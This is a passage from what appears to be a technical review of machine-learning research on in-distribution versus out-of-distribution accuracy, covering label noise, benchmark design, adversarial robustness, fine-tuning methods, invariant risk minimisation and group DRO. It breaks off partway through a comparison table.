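One of their experiments used satellite images of 30 kinds of object, with a training set in which the kind of object correlated with the region of the world. They corrupted training labels with a probability of 0.5 and trained more than 400 networks with different architectures, widths and training settings. Among networks that fitted every noisy training label, those with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. Without label noise, the two accuracies rose together. They also rose together, though less closely, among networks that trained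 on the noisy labels but did not memorise them all, either because training stopped early or because the networks were too small or too constrained.

The spurious correlation with the region was present in all three cases, so it did not cause the inversion by itself. Sanyal and colleagues also report evidence that, without a spurious correlation, label noise does not cause an inversion on these datasets.

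To explain the result, they study a linear classifier with a few signal features, which determine the true label, and many irrelevant nuisance features. The signal features cannot account for wrong labels, so a classifier that fits every training example has to put weight on nuisance features to memorise the mislabelled ones. On new ID inputs, the contributions of the nuisance features vary from one input to the next and largely cancel out. A shift can move many of these features in the same direction, which makes their contributions add up.

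Suppose that $k$ nuisance features have weights between $\tau$ and $M$ in size, and that the shift moves them against the model's prediction by $\gamma$ on average, with random variation $\sigma$. Let $C$ be the highest score that the classifier gives to any input. If $C$ is less than $k\tau\gamma$, an input that the classifier labels as positive changes its label after the shift with a probability of at least

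$$1 - e^{-\Gamma}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{k\,(\tau\gamma - C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}$$

For instance, suppose all the weights are 0.1, with $\gamma = 0.5$, $\sigma = 1$ and $C = 1$. At least 34% of such inputs change their label when there are 30 nuisance features, and nearly all do when there are 100.

When some training labels are wrong, adding more data can raise ID accuracy while lowering OOD accuracy. If 20% of labels are wrong, a model has about 60 mislabelled examples to memorise in a training set of 300, and about 600 in a set of 3,000. In simulations with one signal feature and 299 nuisance features, larger training sets raised ID accuracy with or without label noise, but raised OOD accuracy only when the labels were clean and lowered it when the labels were noisy.

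Whether the two accuracies move in opposite directions depends heavily on the direction of the shift. Miller and colleagues' Gaussian model gives a rising line because its shift is almost perpendicular to the classifier's weights. Sanyal and colleagues write that even a slight departure from the perpendicular is enough for their result. But in their simulations, the falling trend appeared when the shift was within about 45 degrees of the direction most harmful to the model, and faded as the angle approached 90 degrees. A random direction in 300 dimensions is usually within a few degrees of perpendicular to any given direction. So the inversion requires a shift that works against what the model has learned, as when a model relies on the region to identify an object and the link between region and object changes.

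The noise level in the satellite experiment is also extreme. In an experiment with coloured digits, the two accuracies rose together at low noise levels and moved in opposite directions only at higher ones. Label noise may also make a digit's colour a better predictor of its label than its shape is. The colour appears to depend on the corrupted label, so it carries information about wrong labels that the shape does not. If 25% of labels are wrong and the colour matches the label 80% of the time, the shape predicts 75% of labels and the colour 80%. The best ID model would then rely heavily on colour even if it memorised nothing.

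### Are the usual benchmarks too mild?

Another explanation for the many rising lines is that the benchmarks rarely contain the kind of shift that would reverse them. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue this about benchmarks for "domain generalisation" methods, which aim to keep models from relying on spurious correlations. Ordinary ERM does best out of distribution on many of these benchmarks. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks don't test for the harm spurious correlations can do, rather than that the correlations do little harm.

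An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes when a benchmark is suitable. The correlation between the non-causal features and the label must either reverse out of distribution or become much weaker relative to the noise. In the poisoning example, the blood test's correlation with the label would have to reverse, or its noise variance would have to exceed 3. A benchmark with a smaller increase in noise would reward models for relying on the spurious feature.

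When the condition holds, ID and OOD accuracy should not be strongly positively correlated, so researchers can treat a strong positive correlation as a warning that a benchmark is unsuitable. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* reports that most leading OOD datasets show this correlation. It lists the few that don't and recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that abruptly change how features relate to outcomes.

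This is a sound argument about what a benchmark can test, but it can't establish how often ID and OOD accuracy conflict in practice, because the datasets are chosen for lacking a rising line. The benchmarks in the audit may have left out common harmful shifts, or they may show rising lines because the shifts people usually meet are mild. Deciding between these explanations would require a sample of shifts from actual deployments, chosen without regard to the pattern they produce. Salaudeen is concerned with particular cases. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, he objects to the assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment, and points to critical situations where it may not.

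### Adversarial inputs

Teney and colleagues regard adversarial inputs as an extreme distribution shift. The altered images look almost the same as the originals, so the shift is extreme only in how it changes the relation between features and labels. An attacker looks for the features the model relies on and alters them so that they indicate the wrong label.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that resistance to such attacks can necessarily cost accuracy. In their example, one strong feature agrees with the label with probability $p$, say 95%. Many weak features are each barely correlated with the label but together almost determine it. An attacker who can change every feature by a small amount cannot reverse the strong one, but can make the weak ones look exactly as they would for the other class. They prove that any classifier with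 an ordinary accuracy of $1-\delta$ then has an accuracy under attack of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

A classifier with 99% accuracy would score at most 19% under attack, while one that used only the strong feature would score 95% with or without the attack.

This trade-off is unavoidable because the same inputs have different best answers in the two distributions. When the strong feature disagrees with the weak ones, the weak ones are nearly always right in ordinary data, but the strong one is usually right under attack.

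Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) reply in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that standard image datasets are not like this. They measured the distances between images of different classes and found that these images are more than twice as far apart as the usual attacks can move an image, so the same altered image cannot come from two classes. They prove that a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists for data separated in this way, and they attribute the trade-off seen in practice to training methods.

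The two results are compatible because the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' example overlap between classes, while the images in Yang and colleagues' datasets do not. But proving that a suitable classifier exists does not show how to learn it from a limited number of examples.

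## Does fine-tuning cost a pretrained model accuracy on other data?

Pretraining on broader data can remove a conflict between ID and OOD accuracy, as Kaplun and colleagues found with CIFAR-10-Neg. But many people fine-tune a pretrained model before using it, which means training it further on a narrower dataset for their own task. This can reduce its accuracy on other data.

### Two kinds of loss

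Suppose a company fine-tunes a general image model to classify land use in satellite photographs of North America. The model may get worse at classifying land use in photographs of Africa, which is a loss of OOD accuracy on the same task. It may also get worse at a different task it could do before, such as telling dog breeds apart. Researchers call this second loss forgetting. Forgetting doesn't matter to a company that only classifies land use, but the loss of OOD accuracy does if the company plans to work in Africa.

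Fine-tuning has lowered a model's OOD accuracy only if the same model scored higher on OOD data before fine-tuning. Several well-known results instead compare two fine-tuned models with each other, or compare a model's OOD accuracy with the level predicted from its ID accuracy.

### Effective robustness during fine-tuning

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, studied the same task under distribution shift. They measured effective robustness, which is how far OOD accuracy exceeds the level predicted from ID accuracy. They fine-tuned pretrained image networks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet and, after every epoch, tested them on the rebuilt version of that dataset's test set. They also tested the ImageNet networks on ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes, and ImageNet-R, which contains artworks, sculptures and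 other renditions.

Partway through fine-tuning, the pretrained networks had clearly positive effective robustness, while networks trained from random parameters never had much. The pretrained networks' effective robustness shrank as fine-tuning continued. By the end, it had vanished on the rebuilt ImageNet test set, though some remained on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R.

The networks' ID and OOD accuracy both kept rising as they lost effective robustness. For example, the line through Recht and colleagues' two CIFAR-10 models predicts 80% OOD accuracy for a model with 90% ID accuracy, and 92% for one with 97%. A network that goes from 90% ID and 84% OOD accuracy to 97% and 92% loses all four points of its effective robustness, but its OOD accuracy rises by eight points.

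Effective robustness peaked higher in larger networks and in those pretrained on larger, more varied datasets. At their peak, the networks correctly classified about 10% of the images that every other model in the comparison got wrong, so they had learned something the others had not. Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways of preserving this robustness, but none combined it with high ID accuracy.

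### Training all layers or only the last

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) also studied the same task under shift, but compared methods of fine-tuning. A pretrained network needs a new last layer to turn its features into the new task's labels. Full fine-tuning trains this layer and all the earlier ones together. Linear probing trains only the last layer and leaves the features unchanged. Kumar and colleagues also tried training the last layer first and then the whole network.

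| Layers trained | Average ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Only the last | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| The last, then all | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The averages cover six training datasets and ten shifts. On seven of the ten shifts, full fine-tuning had higher ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy than linear probing. Full fine-tuning was better on both measures for the rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, which closely resemble the originals. Linear probing was better on both when the networks were trained on sketches and tested on photographs, paintings and clip art. Its OOD advantage on that shift was 24 points, and without it the average OOD advantage would be about 5 points instead of 7.

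### How full fine-tuning distorts features

Kumar and colleagues explain the lower OOD accuracy of full fine-tuning with a simple model, in which a single feature $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$ feeds into a last layer with weight $v$:

$$f(x) = v\,(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2)$$

Suppose the correct answer is $y = 2x_1 + 2x_2$, and pretraining has found the ideal feature, with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$. The model only has to learn $v = 2$. In the training data for the new task, $x_2$ is always zero, but out of distribution it can be nonzero.

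Linear probing moves $v$ to 2. The model is then correct for every input, including those unlike anything in the training data.

Full fine-tuning can change $v$, $b_1$ and $b_2$. But the gradient for $b_2$ is proportional to $x_2$, which is zero for every training example, so $b_2$ stays at 1. The other two change together until $vb_1 = 2$. If $v$ starts at 0 and the steps are very small, $v^2 - b_1^2$ stays at −1 throughout, and training ends with $v \approx 1.25$ and $b_1 \approx 1.60$. The model is now

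$$f(x) \approx 2x_1 + 1.25x_2$$

This model is still perfect on the training distribution, but for an input with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$ it predicts 1.25 when the answer is 2. Training changed the feature in one direction but not the other, which Kumar and colleagues call feature distortion, and the last layer adapted to the changed direction.

The two-stage method avoids this because $v$ is already 2 when training of the whole model begins, so there is no error left to correct and $b_1$ does not change. Kumar and colleagues prove that this works when the pretrained features are perfect, though in that case linear probing alone would be enough. When the features are imperfect, full fine-tuning has an in-distribution advantage because it can adjust them to fit training data that no last layer could fit alone.

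Stopping full fine-tuning early does not help in this model, because the OOD error stays above zero throughout training. Kumar and colleagues checked this on real networks by using the OOD test data to choose the stopping point and learning rate. Full fine-tuning still averaged only 61.3% OOD accuracy, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

They also measured how far the features of animal photographs moved during full fine-tuning. The average distance was 0.0188 for ID images and 0.0167 for OOD images. ID features moved more, as the theory predicts, but only by 13%. In the example above, by contrast, the feature doesn't change at all in the direction missing from training. The measurements support the proposed remedy more strongly, because the two-stage method moved both sets of features less than a tenth as far as full fine-tuning did.

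The advantage of linear probing depends on good pretrained features and a large shift. Kumar and colleagues report that full fine-tuning can do better out of distribution when the features come from an older pretraining method. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) also tested models on the same task under shift, but among the seven fine-tuning methods it compared, linear probing had the lowest OOD accuracy (61%) and full fine-tuning the highest (73%). So freezing the features does not reliably protect OOD accuracy.

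The two-stage method did not remove every trade-off either. With networks trained on satellite photographs of North America, it was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than full fine-tuning on photographs of Africa and Europe (OOD), but 4.7 points less accurate on those of North America (ID).

### Averaging the weights

CLIP can classify images before any fine-tuning, so we can compare the same model before and after. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, did this for ImageNet and five shifted test sets with the same classes. They then combined the original parameters $\theta_0$ with the fine-tuned parameters $\theta_1$ by taking a weighted average of each pair of numbers:

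$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

The last column of the table uses $\alpha = 0.5$.

| Test images | Original CLIP | Fine-tuned on ImageNet | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 86.2% | 86.8% |
| Rebuilt ImageNet test set | 70.5% | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| ImageNet-R (artworks and other renditions) | 89.0% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| Sketches | 60.9% | 57.9% | 64.7% |
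| ObjectNet | 69.1% | 63.3% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that an older network misclassified) | 77.7% | 65.4% | 79.9% |
| Mean of the five shifted sets | 73.4% | 68.6% | 76.9% |

Here fine-tuning did lower OOD accuracy in absolute terms. It raised accuracy on the rebuilt test set, which resembles ImageNet, but lowered it on the other four. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) reports the same pattern for a smaller CLIP model. Fine-tuning raised that model's ImageNet accuracy from 63.4% to 75.9% but lowered its mean accuracy on shifted sets from 48.7% to 44.2%.

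A random last layer can't fully explain these losses, because Wortsman and colleagues started from the classifier that CLIP builds out of the class names, and OOD accuracy still fell by about five points. Kumar and colleagues' two-stage method improves on ordinary fine-tuning, but the original model may still be better on some shifts. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* reports that another CLIP model scored 77.6% on ImageNet-R before fine-tuning and 72.9% after the two-stage method.

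The averaged model was more accurate than either of its components on all six test sets. This is surprising because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, and averaging two networks trained from separate random starts typically gives one that is no better than guessing. Wortsman and colleagues suggest that averaging works here because fine-tuning starts at $\theta_0$ and stays in a region where models on the straight line between the two have low error. They don't explain why the error stays low along that line.

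Averaging the weights is easier to understand when fine-tuning changes only the last layer, because the result is then the same as averaging the two models' scores for each class. For example, if the original model gives a sketch of a lemon a score of 6 for "lemon" and 2 for "orange", and the fine-tuned model gives it 3 and 4, the averages are 4.5 and 3, so the averaged model correctly chooses "lemon". Wortsman and colleagues found that the original model tends to be more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned model on ImageNet, so the average usually agrees with whichever model is better on that kind of image. With $\alpha = 0.5$, averaging only the last layer raised mean OOD accuracy from 72.6% to 75.9% but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 85.2% to 83.7%. Averaging the whole network, by contrast, improved both.

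Tuning the learning rate was a poor substitute for averaging. Raising it from very small to moderate values increased ImageNet accuracy by 5 points but reduced OOD accuracy by 8. Among higher learning rates, two could give nearly the same ImageNet accuracy but OOD accuracies up to 8 points apart, so a held-out ImageNet test set could not show which model was better under shift. Wortsman and colleagues found no setting that did better than averaging with the best $\alpha$.

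On six further shifts, averaging with $\alpha = 0.5$ raised OOD accuracy by 1.7 to 23.2 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning and lowered ID accuracy by at most 0.3 points. The method needs an original model that can already attempt the task, but it helped even on satellite and wildlife images where CLIP scored below 30% before fine-tuning. All these experiments were on image classification.

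### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers fine-tune language models in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to reproduce example answers from a dataset. In reinforcement learning (RL), it writes its own answers, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on the same task under a change of rules, using an 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2.

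In their card game, the model must combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the OOD test. The other task is to follow directions through a city. The model trains with compass directions such as "northeast" and is tested OOD with relative ones such as "slightly left". Each task has a version that describes the scene in text and one that shows it as an image. The table gives the share of card games solved and the share of correct navigation steps in the OOD tests.

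| Task | Starting point | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

RL improved OOD performance on every task and SFT reduced it. But "generalizes" overstates the result for the card game, where the model still failed 85% of the time after RL. The RL models had also gone through some SFT first, which Chu and colleagues found necessary to stabilize their output format. The study therefore compares SFT followed by RL with longer SFT.

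These tasks don't require a trade-off, because the prompt states which rule applies, and a model that used this information could follow either rule. During SFT the rule never changed, so the model could reach high accuracy without using that part of the prompt. The navigation result looks like an example of this. Guessing among the few possible moves should score well above 1.3%, so the model was probably still answering with compass directions. Fine-tuning may have left its spatial reasoning intact and only stopped it from using the prompt to determine which kind of answer to give.

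### Distance from the original model

Later work on forgetting suggests that RL itself may matter less than how far training moves a model from its original behaviour. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) summarise two studies from 2025 in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that RL and SFT often do equally well on the new task, but RL preserves earlier abilities much better. The amount of forgetting correlated strongly with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen and colleagues traced RL's advantage to training on answers that the model itself produces. They report that other parts of the RL algorithm matter less, and that even data that come only approximately from the current model reduce forgetting substantially.

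The KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. One form of it, for the probabilities that the new and old models give to each answer $a$, is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{new}}\,\|\,p_{\text{old}}) = \sum_a p_{\text{new}}(a)\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(a)}{p_{\text{old}}(a)}$$

Suppose a model solves a problem correctly in one style 30% of the time and in another style 1% of the time, and the rest of its answers are wrong. RL could remove the wrong answers and keep the two styles in the same proportion, which gives a divergence of about 1.2 from the original model. SFT on a dataset that uses only the rare style would make the model always use that style, which gives a divergence of 4.6. Both models would solve the problem every time, but SFT would change the model's behaviour much more. This explains why RL might cause less forgetting, although a correlation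 between divergence and forgetting does not prove causation.

Wang and colleagues tested whether SFT can avoid forgetting if it changes the model more gradually. They fine-tuned models on one of three target tasks: iGSM (artificial arithmetic problems), MedCalc (medical calculations) or IFEval (following precise instructions). They then measured forgetting on six other benchmarks of knowledge, arithmetic and programming. The table gives accuracy on the target task, followed by average accuracy on the other six benchmarks, for a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5.

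| Target task | Before fine-tuning | Standard SFT | SFT with a tenth of the learning rate | Anchored Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iGSM | 18% / 57% | 100% / 2% | 93% / 50% | 94% / 53% |
| MedCalc | 13% / 57% | 57% / 3% | 54% / 48% | 56% / 51% |
| IFEval | 40% / 57% | 69% / 52% | 45% / 55% | 65% / 54% |

Standard SFT had the highest target score on all three tasks with the Qwen model, and on two of the three with a similar Llama model. After standard SFT on iGSM or MedCalc, the Qwen model lost nearly all the abilities that the other benchmarks measure, but it lost only five points on them after training on IFEval, so severe forgetting isn't inevitable.

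These scores may reflect lost habits of answering as well as lost ability. After SFT on iGSM, the model scored 3% on a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, which is worse than guessing. Wang and colleagues also describe a model asked to make 78 from 55, 56 and 77. The original model correctly answered 77 + 56 − 55. After SFT on iGSM at the low learning rate, the model began defining variables, much as in its training problems, and incorrectly answered (55 + 56) × 77.

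Anchored Learning, their own method, begins by training an ordinary SFT model and freezing it. It then returns to the original model and improves it in five rounds. In each round, it mixes the predictions of the current model $p_t$ and the frozen one $p_{\text{SFT}}$ to form a target $q_t$:

$$q_t(a) \propto p_t(a)^{1-\alpha}\,p_{\text{SFT}}(a)^{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the target lies halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale. The current model trains towards this target, and the next round forms a new target from the trained model. This takes about 1.5 to 2 times the computation of standard SFT.

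Wang and colleagues prove a limit on how far each target can be from the current model, but this limit on single steps can't fully explain why the model retains so much of what it learned earlier. They also show, for a version that mixes the probabilities directly, that if every round matched its target exactly, the model would converge to the frozen SFT model, which has lost nearly all of that earlier learning. After five rounds with $\alpha = 0.5$, the original distribution would make up only 1/32 of the mixture. The benefit must therefore depend on rounds that don't match their targets exactly, or on how gradual training changes the model's answers outside the target task.

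Most of the improvement on iGSM and MedCalc came from a lower learning rate, which kept general accuracy at 48% to 50%. On IFEval, however, the same low rate produced only a small gain on the target task. Training the model on its own correct answers to iGSM problems left average general accuracy unchanged but raised iGSM accuracy only from 18% to 25%, perhaps because the model produced too few correct answers to learn from.

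Forgetting also accumulates when developers fine-tune a model several times. After the Qwen model was trained on iGSM, then MedCalc, then IFEval, its iGSM accuracy had fallen from 94% to 70% with Anchored Learning and from 93% to 33% with the low learning rate.

### Do gains on one shifted test carry over to another?

Wortsman and colleagues' fine-tuned CLIP improved on one shifted test set and got worse on four, so whether fine-tuning appears to help can depend on the test set. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* examines this in language models. It fine-tunes OPT and OLMo2 models on natural language inference and, at several points during training, tests them on seven other datasets for the same task.

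To control for ID accuracy, the study fits a regression $f^d$ that predicts accuracy on each shifted dataset $d$ at checkpoint $t$, then correlates what is left over (the residuals) for each pair of datasets:

$$e_t^d = s_t^d - f^d(s_t^{\text{ID}}), \qquad \rho^{d_1,d_2} = \mathrm{corr}(e^{d_1}, e^{d_2})$$

Some of the correlations were positive and others negative. If some checkpoints had simply found a better solution to the task, they should have had positive residuals on most datasets, which would have made the correlations positive. The correlation between the same two datasets could also be positive for one model and negative for another, and neither larger models nor a different training set made the correlations consistently stronger. A better-than-expected result on one shifted test is therefore weak evidence that a model will do better than expected on another.

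Raw accuracies also differed widely. The largest OPT model, fine-tuned on one inference dataset, scored 86.0% on a second and 49.7% on a third, where guessing would score 50%. The experiments covered only one task and used at most 128 training examples per run, so the pattern might be more regular with ordinary amounts of data.

### Fine-tuning against spurious features

If fine-tuning can make a model rely on spurious features, it might also teach a model to ignore them. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* with models that answer questions about images. They searched GPT-4o's errors on existing benchmarks for cases where a misleading feature had probably caused the mistake, such as wrongly concluding that someone carrying ski poles is skiing. Their dataset, SpuriVerse, contains 124 spurious correlations of this kind, each with one original image and ten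 artificial ones.

They fine-tuned two models on the artificial images for some of the correlations, then tested the models on original images for the other correlations. They also tested the models on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks to measure how training on unusual cases affects the same general task on its usual distribution.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama, misleading / ordinary | Qwen, misleading / ordinary |
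|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% / 73.4% | 35.2% / 81.2% |
| Artificial misleading images | 80.0% / 56.8% | 78.4% / 67.2% |
| Artificial misleading images and ordinary ones | 71.2% / 64.7% | 64.8% / 74.5% |
| Original misleading images | 59.2% / 66.5% | 45.6% / 81.4% |

Training on the artificial images greatly improved accuracy on kinds of misleading image that the models had not trained on, but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 to 17 points. Adding ordinary questions to the training data reduced both the gain and the loss. Training on the small set of original images raised Qwen's accuracy on misleading cases by 10 points and did not lower it on ordinary ones.

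Yang and colleagues suggest that models rely on shortcuts for their usual accuracy, so penalising shortcuts in training lowers it. That is possible, since an umbrella is evidence of rain. But the artificial training images contain only cases where the obvious answer is wrong, so a model could do well on them by learning a new shortcut, avoiding whichever answer looks most likely at first. This would also help on new misleading images and hurt on ordinary ones, without improving the model's understanding of the scene.

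This trade-off would raise Llama's overall accuracy only if misleading cases made up more than 30% of all questions. They are probably far rarer, since Yang and colleagues' reviewers accepted 194 cases from benchmarks with 55,911 questions. However, the search covered only GPT-4o's errors.

A prompt achieved part of the gain with much less loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. Yang and colleagues told three models that an image might contain misleading features and asked them to describe these before answering. Accuracy on the misleading images rose by 14 to 26 points, while accuracy on ordinary questions changed by two points or less.

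## Which methods raise accuracy on unseen distributions, and at what cost?

The SpuriVerse experiments trained models to ignore misleading features, but people first had to search for examples of those features. Other training methods use data from several environments, or labels that divide the training data into groups. Some raise OOD accuracy considerably when a spurious feature's correlation with the label reverses, but they usually lower ID accuracy by a few points. On many standard benchmarks, they do no better than well-tuned ERM.

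### Invariant risk minimisation

Suppose 80% of the cow photographs from one country show green pastures, and 90% of those from another do. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) pools the two sets, so the model may rely on the pasture to recognise cows. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) proposes keeping the sets separate, because the difference between them shows that the link between cows and pastures is unstable.

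Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for a representation $\Phi$, a function that turns the input into features, such that a single classifier $w$ on top of it is the best possible one in every training environment $e$:

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi) \text{ for all } e$$

Without the constraint, this would be ERM. The constraint is hard to enforce, because checking it means solving a separate optimisation problem for each environment. In practice, Arjovsky and colleagues fix $w$ at the number 1 and add a penalty:

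$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \Big[R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\lVert \nabla_{w|w=1} R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

The penalty is positive if scaling all the model's outputs slightly up or down would lower its loss in at least one environment. The number $\lambda$ sets how much invariance counts relative to the average loss.

In the poisoning example, suppose that the blood test's noise variance $s$ is 1 in one training hospital and 3 in another. For a model with weight $a$ on the dose and $b$ on the blood test, the penalty in a hospital is zero only if

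$$a + 2b = (a+b)^2 + b^2(1+s)$$

Only the right-hand side depends on $s$, so the equation can hold in both hospitals only if $b = 0$. Then $a$ must be 0 or 1, and $a = 1$ gives the lower error. With a very large $\lambda$, IRM therefore uses the dose and not the blood test.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on coloured images of handwritten digits. They labelled digits 0 to 4 as 0 and digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped 25% of the labels at random. They then coloured each image red or green. The colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment.

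| Model | Accuracy in the training environments | Accuracy in the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

IRM gained about 50 points over ERM in the test environment and lost about 17 in training. The true loss of ID accuracy is probably closer to 14 points, because ERM's 87.4% training accuracy must include some memorised labels. On new images from the two training environments, colour would predict the label correctly 85% of the time on average, and no classifier that sees only the image could do better.

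Later tests on coloured digits were less favourable. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports that the practical version of IRM can fail on variants of the task, most clearly when colour is the invariant feature and the digit is unstable. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), IRM did no better than ERM on another set of coloured digits, although a model that saw only grey images did perfectly. Each label in that set had two colours, and one version of the experiment changed only how often each colour appeared. If the labels had no colours in common, colour identified the label equally well in every environment, so IRM's criterion gave no basis for discarding it.

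### How many environments does IRM need?

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study a model with invariant features and $d_e$ environmental features, whose relation to the label varies between environments. They prove that if the observed input is a linear function of these features, IRM recovers the best invariant predictor when there are more than $d_e$ training environments. With $d_e$ or fewer, the solution with the lowest loss also uses environmental features.

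Two background features of animal photographs, such as greenness and texture, might each be normally distributed with a variance of 1 and have a positive mean for cows and a negative mean for other animals. In one country, the means are ±0.9 for greenness and ±0.3 for texture. In another, they are ±0.3 and ±0.9. Each feature's means differ between the countries, but the sum of the two features has a mean of ±1.2 in both. A classifier that uses only the sum is right 80% of the time in each country, and nothing in the data suggests that the sum is unreliable. In a third country, where the signs of all the means are reversed, the classifier is right 20% of the time.

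If the animal's shape alone allowed 75% accuracy, this background classifier would beat the best invariant classifier in both training countries. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that this can happen in general. Training data from a third country with means of ±0.5 and ±0.1 would show that the sum is unstable. But photographs may have hundreds of unstable features, and few datasets have hundreds of environments. The coloured digits have only one unstable feature and two training environments.

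If the input is a nonlinear function of the features, even many environments may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves like the best invariant one near the training environments and like ERM everywhere else. The share of training data on which it departs from the invariant predictor is at most

$$p_\epsilon = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{8}\,d_e\min\{\epsilon-1,(\epsilon-1)^2\}\right)$$

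where $\epsilon > 1$ sets how large a region around each training environment counts as near. With 100 environmental features and $\epsilon = 2$, this is fewer than four inputs in a million, so the IRM penalty hardly detects the difference. In an environment far enough from the training ones, the predictor matches ERM on nearly all inputs. If the environmental features' relation to the label reverses strongly enough there, it is wrong almost every time.

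The proof shows that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that training may often favour it, because it has a lower loss than the invariant predictor on the few inputs where the two differ. Even so, the result shows that a low IRM penalty in training does not, in general, guarantee invariance elsewhere.

### Group distributionally robust optimisation

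When people already know which feature is spurious, they can use it to divide the training data into groups, as Sagawa and colleagues did with the backgrounds on Waterbirds. Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises the loss of the group where the model does worst:

$$\min_f \max_g \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}[\ell(y, f(x))]$$

During training, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it when the group's loss is high, so the network learns more from the groups it does badly on.

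Group DRO doesn't help if the network can memorise the training set, because the loss is then close to zero in every group. On photographs of celebrities, where the task is to recognise blond hair and gender is the spurious feature, ERM and group DRO both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% with ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped training early or penalised large parameters at least a thousand times more strongly than usual. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 84.6% for group DRO and 21.3% for ERM. ERM could no longer memorise the exceptions, so it gave up accuracy on them to do well on the larger groups.

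Small groups also tend to have a larger gap between training and test loss. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a tuned constant. The added term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. This adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

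The table shows average (ID) accuracy, followed by worst-group accuracy, after a wider search over settings. "Balanced sampling" means ordinary training that draws equally often from every group.

| Dataset | ERM | Balanced sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| Celebrity photographs | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
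| MNLI sentence pairs | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

Group DRO's in-distribution accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 points lower than ERM's, but its worst-group accuracy was 11 to 41 points higher. Balanced sampling, a simpler method, achieved most of that gain on the two image datasets. All these gains required someone to know the spurious feature in advance and label it in the training data.

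Group DRO prepares a model for any mixture of the training groups, while IRM aims to work in environments outside those mixtures. To see how this affects their errors in the poisoning example, suppose all three methods train on equal amounts of data from the hospitals with $s = 1$ and $s = 3$, and group DRO treats each hospital as a group.

| Method | Weight on the blood test | Error at $s=1$ | $s=3$ | $s=5$ | $s=9$ |
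|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.44 |
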